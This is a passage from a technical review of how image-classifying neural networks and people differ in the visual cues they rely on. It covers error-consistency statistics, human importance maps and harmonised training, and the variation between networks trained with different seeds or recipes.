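On five kinds of image (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and images without fine detail), people were more accurate than most networks, and a network's accuracy predicted its agreement with people almost perfectly. On the other 12 kinds, networks often did better than people, and more accurate networks did not agree with people more. The ceiling on kappa would tend to produce both patterns. If people score 75%, the ceiling rises from 0.56 to 1 as a network improves from 54% to 75%, then falls to 0.27 as it improves to 95%. So the results for the five kinds of image don't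 establish that more accurate networks use cues more like people do.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make the same errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two ResNet-50s trained on different collections, such as ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet, should agree much less than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same one. A ResNet-50 should also agree more with a ViT, which is flexible enough to learn the same shortcuts, than with a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Geirhos and colleagues report evidence for both predictions. If the hypothesis is right, high agreement reflects shared cues, but it is caused by shared training data rather than similar architectures.

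### How many images a comparison needs

Kappa depends partly on which images are in the test. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann gave a confidence interval for each CNN's average kappa with people, based on how much the values for individual people varied. Klein and colleagues calculated intervals by bootstrapping. They drew thousands of random sets of trials from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa for each set. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

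With 400 images, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and networks that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes 1,600 images and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 6,400. Differences of a hundredth, like those between AlexNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S in the table above, are far too small to interpret. Two networks can be compared on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which would give an interval about 0.02 wide, but people can't classify that many.

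Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, and never above 90%. Kappa becomes unstable near perfect accuracy, and it is 0 if one observer makes no errors, however accurate the other is. They also show that when people are right on exactly half the images, kappa equals the share of outcomes a network copies from them, whatever the network's own accuracy. That makes kappa easier to interpret, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high it can be. A network that is right on 95% of the images can agree with these people on at most 55% of them, so kappa can't exceed 0.10.

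When the data for the 52 networks were resampled, people still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people. The ranking of the networks was less certain. A typical resample kept about 94% of pairs of networks in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.88), but every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain and behaviour of primates, a CLIP model was the most consistent with people, and any of the next nine could have been second.

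### Images that every network gets right or wrong

Networks can also agree because some images are easy for all classifiers and others are hard for all of them. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (*Trivial or impossible*, 2021) trained 13 CNNs on ImageNet, most of them versions of ResNet-18. They changed one thing at a time, such as the initial weights, the order of the images, the optimiser, the learning rate or the architecture. Accuracies ranged from 66% to 71%. Kappa between each variant and the base network was about 0.7, whatever they changed. Changing the architecture gave about the same kappa as retraining the base network with no differences except tiny random variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

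All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the validation images and all were wrong on 14.3%. If every image were equally difficult and the networks' errors were unrelated, all 13 would be right on only about 0.8% of images (0.69^13). The images that all the networks got right or all got wrong are enough to produce most of the agreement. If the networks had erred independently on the remaining 37.5%, kappa over the whole set would still have been about 0.57.

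Meding and colleagues found much the same distribution for 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible, including a ViT, a BagNet, CLIP and a network trained on stylized images. They classed an image as trivial if at least 10 of the networks got it right, and as impossible if at least 10 got it wrong. By this rule, 46.0% of images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. When they removed both groups from the test set, kappa fell sharply and was close to zero for many pairs of networks. They conclude that the networks had learned different decision rules, and that the trivial and impossible images had hidden this difference.

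The removal exaggerates these differences somewhat, because it discards images on which the networks agree. With only two networks, discarding every image that both get right or both get wrong would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues reply, correctly, that any two of their networks could still have agreed on the remaining images. The distortion is also much smaller with 11 networks than with two. Choosing the images with one group of networks and calculating kappa for another would remove the distortion.

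Wrong labels explain only a small part of the impossible images. About 6% of ImageNet's validation images are mislabelled, and leaving them out hardly changed the distribution. To look for other causes, Meding and colleagues asked eight people about 100 images from each group. Networks averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main subject, 44% where people were unsure whether there was one, and 37% where there was none. They averaged 61% on objects shown in a normal way and 34% on very odd presentations. In a separate test, people who saw one trivial and one impossible image guessed correctly 81% of the time which was easier for a network.

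Two networks that use quite different cues can both misclassify a photograph of a desk that has ten objects on it but only one label, so shared errors on such images are little evidence of a shared strategy. But every network can misclassify a cow on a beach because they all rely on grass, and that image would also count as impossible. Kappa can't distinguish these two cases, so high agreement among networks doesn't rule out the differences in reliance that appear when experimenters remove a cue. A kappa near zero on the in-between images also doesn't establish that two networks use different cues, since small random differences in training may determine the answer near a decision boundary.

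### Maps of what people consider important

A second line of research compared which parts of an image are useful to networks and to people. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used maps of pixel importance from two online games. In both games, one player sees a photograph and selects the parts that seem important for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary and the CNN VGG16 in ClickMe. The importance of a pixel is the probability that players select it.

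Clicktionary produced maps for 200 images and ClickMe for 196,499. The ClickMe maps are less reliable, and since players were trying to help VGG16, they may have learned to select what works for that network. In both games, the maps record what people think is useful, which may not be what they use when they glance at a picture.

For each of 84 networks, Fel and colleagues calculated a gradient map, which shows how strongly the network's output responds to a very small change in each pixel. They chose this method because it works the same way on every network and has no settings to adjust. For each image, they calculated the rank correlation between the network's map and the human map. They then averaged these correlations and divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A network whose maps matched the human ones as well as people match each other would score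 100%.

DenseNet-121 had the highest score, at 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. People mostly selected parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the background. Clicktionary's maps gave a similar result.

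The scores are low even compared with a simple baseline. Players' selections tend to lie near the middle of the picture, so Fel and colleagues used the average of all ClickMe maps as a prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this baseline.

Two observers can find the same region important but need to see different amounts of it to classify the image. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed 199 people the Clicktionary photographs with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible and everything else replaced by noise. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photograph showed an animal. The networks classified the same images, and the comparison was how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more pixels became visible. Here too, more accurate networks tended to be less like people. This time the most similar network was the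 BagNet with an accuracy of 63%.

Human choices determined which pixels were visible in the animal test. Funke and colleagues identified the same problem in comparisons based on minimal image crops. They also describe the reverse case, in which a network's responses determined the crops, and the network's recognition dropped considerably at the last step while people's dropped little. A useful counterpart to the animal test would reveal pixels in order of their importance to a network's recognition.

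### Training networks on the human maps

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to produce maps like the human ones. They call the method the neural harmonizer. It adds a second term to the usual training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert [z(P_i(g))]_+ - [z(P_i(h))]_+ \big\rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors in classification, $g$ is the network's gradient map and $h$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$th of several sizes, so that the two maps have to match in both their broad layout and their details. The function $z$ rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the brackets keep only values above the average. The method therefore compares only the most important regions. $\lambda$ sets how much the maps count. (The full objective also includes a standard penalty on large weights.)

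Fel and colleagues trained a VGG16, a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-B0 and a ViT this way. The ViT's alignment on the ClickMe validation images rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNet-B0 improved mainly in alignment. They confirmed that ResNet-50 and VGG16 reach only their published accuracies when trained with the same recipe but without the human maps, so the maps seem to account for the accuracy gains in those two networks. A network can therefore have both high accuracy and human-like maps, so the decline in alignment among recent networks isn't an unavoidable result of higher accuracy.

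The higher alignment score is weak evidence that the networks changed which cues they use, because the training optimised that score. A network might acquire a different gradient map without relying on different parts of the image. The animal test is better evidence, because the harmonised networks, especially the ViT, responded to partly revealed images more like people do, although they had not been trained on that task. But the test is not fully independent of the training, since the networks learned from human maps and the test images reveal the regions that people consider important. Neither result shows whether the networks now use the shape, texture or colour of those regions.

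### Whether gradient maps show what a network uses

A gradient map shows the effect of a very small change, which can differ considerably from the effect of removing a cue. Suppose a network's score for "cow" is the larger of two numbers, 5 for the muzzle and 4.9 for the hide. A slight change to the muzzle changes the score, but a slight change to the hide does not, so the gradient map marks only the muzzle. Yet removing the muzzle lowers the score by just 0.1, because the hide still gives 4.9. If another network has 4.9 for the muzzle and 5 for the hide, the two maps don't overlap at all, although the networks use the same cues in nearly the same way. Comparisons of sufficient sets have a similar weakness when they include only the first of several sets.

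In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) measured how much an importance map depends on the method that produces it. They fine-tuned networks of 11 architectures to recognise ten kinds of object and made maps with 12 methods. Some methods use gradients, and others hide patches of the image or switch off internal features. Maps of the same network made with different methods differed far more than maps of separately trained copies made with one method. A ranking of networks based on one method, such as the ranking of the 84 networks by raw gradients, may therefore not hold for another. If newer architectures have noisier gradients, their measured alignment would fall even if they used the same regions as older ones.

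In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that importance maps were good enough to expose simple biases but of little use to people trying to understand a network in complex cases. He suggests that the networks' strategies may be too unlike human reasoning, which harmonised training is meant to address, or that the maps may reveal too little, since they mark a location without identifying what the network detects there.

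### Testing maps on people

Muzellec and colleagues propose choosing among maps by their effect on behaviour. Their method, Masked Attribution-based Probing of Strategies (MAPS), has three steps:

1. They choose the network that finds the same images easy and hard as the observer they want to study.
2. They make an importance map of each image for that network, and hide all but the highest-ranked pixels.
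3. They test whether the images that were easy or hard in full are also easy or hard when masked.

The third step requires more than high accuracy. When people saw the object without its background, they were 93% correct, but their accuracy on individual images correlated at only 0.38 with their accuracy on the full pictures. With Bubbles-based masks that left 80% of the pixels visible, they were 83% correct, and the correlation was 0.56. Muzellec and colleagues infer that the object alone is enough for recognition but does not account for what people normally use. With only 40 images, the 95% interval for the 0.56 correlation is roughly 0.30 to 0.74, so some of the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

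The method was first tested on pairs of networks, whose maps could be compared directly. For most networks, the mapping methods that gave a pair more similar maps also produced masked images on which the pair's accuracies were more strongly correlated. Averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of the image gave the highest accuracy correlation on average, 0.73. Deconvolution gave the lowest, 0.66, and raw gradients ranked in the middle.

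This validation doesn't establish that a map shows what either network uses. A method that only traced the edges in a photograph would give any two networks the same map. The masked images would then contain the object's outline, and both networks might classify the same ones correctly. The method could therefore pass the test even though its maps don't depend on the networks.

Another 56 people saw images masked using ConvNeXt, the network that best matched human behaviour on full images. They were at least 84% correct even with 5% of the pixels visible, and significantly more accurate than with Bubbles masks. Their accuracy on individual images followed the pattern for full images somewhat more closely than with Bubbles, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The method also needs fewer trials than the Bubbles experiment, which required about 46,000. As with retraining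 on selected pixels, the mask itself may help people recognise the object, because pixels selected by a network that has recognised a dog can outline the dog.

Among the 11 networks, the more accurate ones matched people's image-by-image performance better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Fel and colleagues had found that more accurate networks were less like people, but their result concerns where the gradients are large rather than which images are difficult, so the two findings are compatible. A network can do poorly on the same images as people, perhaps because those images contain several objects or an odd view, and still use different parts of the images that both recognise.

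## The same network trained with another random seed or training recipe

Most of the comparisons so far used one trained copy of each network. If another copy of ResNet-50, trained the same way from different initial weights, relied on different cues, the results would describe only the copy tested. Researchers have compared such copies by their internal activations and by their accuracy on altered images. Others have studied how the training data and recipe determine which cue a network learns.

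### Ten copies of one network

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a small CNN called All-CNN-C on CIFAR-10. The copies were trained on the same images in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All ten were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate.

A unit in one copy has no fixed counterpart in another, so the experimenters compared distances between images instead.

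1. They gave a copy 1,000 test images and recorded one layer's activations for each.
2. For each of the 499,500 pairs of images, they calculated how different the two patterns of activation were (one minus their correlation).
3. They correlated one copy's distances with another's and squared the result, which they call representational consistency. It is 100% if the distances in one copy predict those in the other perfectly.

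Consistency between the copies was very high in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer. In a second small CNN, consistency fell to 71%. Ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet differed most in the first fully connected layer, where consistency was 62%, but it rose to 84% in the penultimate layer. Mehrer and colleagues also trained pairs of All-CNN-C networks from the same initial weights on separate halves of the images. Changing the images affected consistency about as much as changing the initial weights.

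Most of the differences between the copies were within classes. When the experimenters averaged the activations for each class and compared the distances between the averages, consistency in the last layer was 88%. The copies largely agreed on which classes are alike, but not on which pictures within a class are alike. Training requires a network to separate the classes but doesn't specify how to arrange the pictures within each class.

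The 44% also depends on the distance measure, since Euclidean distance gave 74%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the original 44% to at most 65%.

### Different activations, same cues

As with the networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained separately, copies with different activations may rely on the same cues. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, and the "cow" score depends only on the first, which responds to hides. The second unit responds to brightness in one copy and to the number of animals in the other. The distances between the images' activations then differ between the copies, but both copies give the same answers and lose the same accuracy when an experimenter removes the hide. Copies with identical activations can also rely on different cues, because one output layer may use the first unit and the other the second.

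Mehrer and colleagues found most of the divergence within classes, where differences are least likely to change an answer. These differences could still determine which unusual pictures are misclassified.

Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026), in *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations*, propose that a difference between two networks is meaningful only if it exceeds the change within one network when the images are mildly transformed. They liken that change to a person's passing state, as opposed to a lasting trait. They compared 19 networks, including ResNets, transformers and CLIP models, using transformations that kept classification performance above 95%. Most pairs of networks differed by more than this within-network change.

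They also measured how much the transformations changed each network's distances between images. Architecture accounted for 96.5% of the variance in these changes, the choice of images for 1.3% and the choice of transformations for 2.3%. These shares total about 100%, so any effect of seed or recipe is included in the 96.5%. CLIP, for example, differs from an ImageNet-trained ResNet in its training data as well as its design. The analysis shows that the 19 networks differ consistently, but not that architecture is the reason.

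### Equal on ImageNet, unequal on pixelated photographs

Accuracy on altered images is closer to a measure of cue use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new images of the same kind as the training images. Those networks may behave differently on other images, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the procedure returns.

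When several cues serve equally well, different copies of a network may learn different ones. This differs from a flaw in the data that affects every copy. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network that uses the ink will score better on such photographs, so every well-trained copy should learn to use it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger CNN, from one network pre-trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

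| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores on pixelated photographs is far too large to be chance. If each copy's errors were independent across images, the standard deviation of the scores over 50,000 images would be at most 0.2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen ResNet-50s would differ by 2.7 points on average, and one pair in 20 would differ by more than 6.7 points. A five-point gap on this test between one ResNet-50 and one copy of another network could therefore be due to the seed alone.

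Copies that did better on ImageNet did not reliably do better on the corrupted photographs, and copies that did better on one corruption did not reliably do better on another. The copies therefore don't seem to differ simply in overall robustness.

Pixelation removes fine detail, so a copy that loses more accuracy may rely more on it. But pixelation also adds block edges, and some copies may react more strongly to those, as with the seams in Burgert and colleagues' shuffled images. D'Amour and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

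Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. This is weaker evidence that they rely on different cues, because when both networks are wrong, they can still choose different answers from hundreds of wrong ones.

The researchers found similar differences in networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Two copies fine-tuned with different seeds were almost equally well calibrated (their confidence matched how often they were right about equally closely) on images from the four camera types used in training. Their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type.

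The only measurements of a named cue across seeds come from their language models. Copies of the same model trained with different seeds varied considerably in how closely their associations between occupations and gender followed employment statistics.

### ModelDiff: from training images to a named cue

Changing the training recipe can also alter which cues a network uses, and an experimenter may not know which cue to test. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) looks for the changed cues by comparing which training images each network's predictions depend on. When a network that relies on texture classifies a cat in an odd pose, its prediction should depend on training images with similar fur, while a network that relies on shape should depend more on images with similar poses.

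1. They train many networks with one recipe, each on a random half of the training images.
2. For each test image, they fit a linear formula that predicts the network's margin, its score for the right class relative to the other classes, from the training images it saw. The weight $\theta_i$ estimates how much training image $i$ raises the margin.
3. They do the same for the second recipe and scale each list of weights to length 1. From the first list they subtract the part that it shares with the second:

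$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)} \cdot \theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

4. They apply principal component analysis to the remainders for all test images. This finds combinations of training images that matter to the first recipe but much less to the second.
5. They look at the test images most closely associated with each combination, guess which cue these have in common, and add it to other images. If the guess is right, confidence in the class should rise more under the first recipe.

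For example, with three training images, the weights might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) under the first recipe and (1, 0, 0) under the second. The subtraction leaves (0, 0.6, 0), so the second training image has weight only under the first recipe.

In one case, Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 ResNet-18s with the usual random crops and flips and 120,000 without, all on images of 17 kinds of animal from ImageNet. One of the combinations pointed to salamanders with yellow polka dots. When the researchers added a faint pattern of these dots to images of all classes, average confidence in "salamander" rose by 14% in the networks trained with crops and flips and by 2% in the others. A stronger pattern widened the gap. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that random crops make networks rely more on texture.

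Learning rate and batch size affected how strongly networks responded to a cue. On CIFAR-10, adding a small pattern of rectangles that resembled a truck's windows raised confidence in "truck" by 7% in networks trained with a low learning rate and large batches, and by 2% in networks trained with a high learning rate and small batches.

Shah and colleagues found similar combinations when they applied the method only to test images on which the models trained with the two recipes gave the same answer. The method can therefore detect differences that error consistency cannot.

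The recipes in these comparisons produced different accuracies (89% with augmentation and 81% without in the salamander case), so the comparisons don't show equally accurate networks using different cues. Adding dots to images shows that dots can push a network towards "salamander", but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the network would lose on real salamanders without their dots. The method averages over thousands of networks, so it attributes the difference to the recipe but can't describe any single trained network.

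### Which cue a network learns when several would do

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on images of simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. If class 1 contains only white squares and class 2 only red ellipses, a network's answer for a red square shows which cue it has learned, with "2" indicating colour and "1" indicating shape.

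Researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a small ViT, each from ten different sets of initial weights. All three architectures classified almost entirely by colour, and the results varied little between initial weights. When colour was no longer informative, the networks relied mainly on size.

On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the class, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No cue dominated as strongly as colour had. The fully connected network's results varied slightly more between copies. The three cues together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy, so the networks must also have used some unlabelled cue.

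Scimeca and colleagues explain the order in which networks prefer cues by how complex each cue is. The smallest ResNet-20 they found that could learn colour had about 1,200 parameters, compared with 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. A network with 273,000 parameters could not learn orientation. According to a theory they cite, random weights are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at a network that uses a simple cue.

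Researchers disturbed the weights of networks that relied on one cue, then retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that relied on colour returned to colour even after large disturbances, while those that relied on shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour as the disturbance grew.

The measure of complexity is partly circular, because it comes from one of the architectures whose preference it is meant to explain. Two very different architectures also relied on colour, which is better evidence. Colour is unusually easy to extract from plain figures on a black background. In photographs it is often a poor guide to the class, and most of the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested lost little accuracy without it.

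A cue can also win because it is more reliable. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, assigned a texture to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and blended it faintly into the photographs. They varied the probability $p$ that the texture matched the class. With $K$ classes, the texture then carries this much information about the label, in bits:

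$$I = \log_2 K - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(K-1)$$

Here $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the texture matches.

A small CNN and a ResNet-18 were trained at each level of reliability, then trained further on images whose textures strongly predicted the class. The table shows how the networks classified images where object and texture conflicted, averaged over both networks and three seeds.

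| Texture matches class in first stage | Object answers | Texture answers | Texture answers after one further epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 31% | 7% | 83% |
| 25% | 24% | 29% | 94% |
| 50% | 15% | 56% | 98% |
| 75% | 9% | 75% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At 50% reliability, the texture carries only 0.74 of a possible 3.32 bits, but the networks already followed it in most conflicts. When the texture stayed reliable, the networks still followed it in 98% of conflicts even if the photographs were made harder to see.

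Park and colleagues expected a texture's reliability early in training to shape what a network relies on later. With these photographs, one epoch (one pass through the new training images) removed most of the early difference, so the most recent data mattered more. The networks were also poor at recognising the objects, so there was little object recognition for the texture to disrupt. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the early stage had a more lasting effect. When the digit and texture conflicted, a small CNN still named the digit 63% of the time after one further epoch if the texture had initially matched the digit 25% of the time, compared with 13% if it had matched 75% of the time.

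### Paths between networks that use different cues

All the weights of a network together define a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Two trained networks are mode connected if a path between their points exists along which the loss, the quantity that training minimises, never rises above the level at the ends. The simplest path is a straight line:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2$$

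Two networks may compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. The straight line between their weights can then fail only because averaging the weights mixes unrelated units. Researchers therefore reorder the units of one network to match the other before testing the line.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested whether paths of low loss also join networks that use different cues. They added a box of 3 by 3 pixels, whose position indicated the class, to CIFAR-10 images. Networks relied on the box only if they had been trained with it. The researchers could join the two kinds of network by a curved path of low loss but not by a straight one, even after reordering the units. Scimeca and colleagues also found curved paths between networks that relied on different cues, and along each path reliance usually switched quickly from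 one cue to the other.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight path joins two networks, even after reordering, the networks must use different cues. They prove this only for a simplified case. As further evidence, they report that when they fine-tuned a network on images without the box at a low learning rate, a straight path usually still led back to the original network, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box.

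They then devised a form of fine-tuning to break this connection. It raises the loss along the straight path to the old network and brings together the average activations for images of the same class with and without the box. The table shows ResNet-18s first trained on a set of images, 60% of which had the box, and then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Box at the right position | Box at a random position | Right box, random image |
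|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Breaking the connection | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

On images without the box, the two networks' accuracies are within two points of each other. But moving the box to a random position lowers one network's accuracy by 75 points and leaves the other's unchanged.

If the conjecture holds, a barrier on the straight path between networks trained with two different seeds would indicate that they use different cues, so researchers could compare them without choosing a cue in advance. But a barrier might also remain because the researchers had not found the right reordering. A straight path without a barrier doesn't show that the networks use the same cues, because in simple cases such a path can join networks that use different cues of similar complexity. Lubana and colleagues tested networks whose training data differed,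 so their results don't show whether different seeds lead to different cues.

### How much each study attributes to seed, recipe and architecture

The studies measured different quantities, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Study | Quantity | Seed | Recipe or data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrer | Consistency of internal distances, last layer of All-CNN-C | 44% | Similar with separate training images | Not compared |
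| Peng | Disturbance by image transformations | Not separated | Not separated | 96.5% of variance, including recipe and seed |
| D'Amour | Accuracy on pixelated photographs | Standard deviation of 2.4 points (ResNet-50) or 0.8 (BiT) | Not separated | Not separated |
| Shah | Rise in "salamander" confidence with dots | Averaged out | 14% with augmentation, 2% without | Held fixed |
| Scimeca | Cue learned from simple figures | Little variation | Not compared | Colour in all three |
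| Park | Texture answers before further training | Averaged out | 7% to 100% | Averaged out |
| Lubana | Accuracy lost when the box moves | Averaged out | 75 points or none | Not compared here |

None of these studies tested many copies of one image classifier, differing only in seed, on images with shape, texture and colour removed in turn. Burgert and colleagues measured the reliance profile of one copy of each network, so the normal variation between copies is unknown. Testing D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNet-50s in this way would be enough to estimate that variation for their architecture and training recipe, without training new networks.
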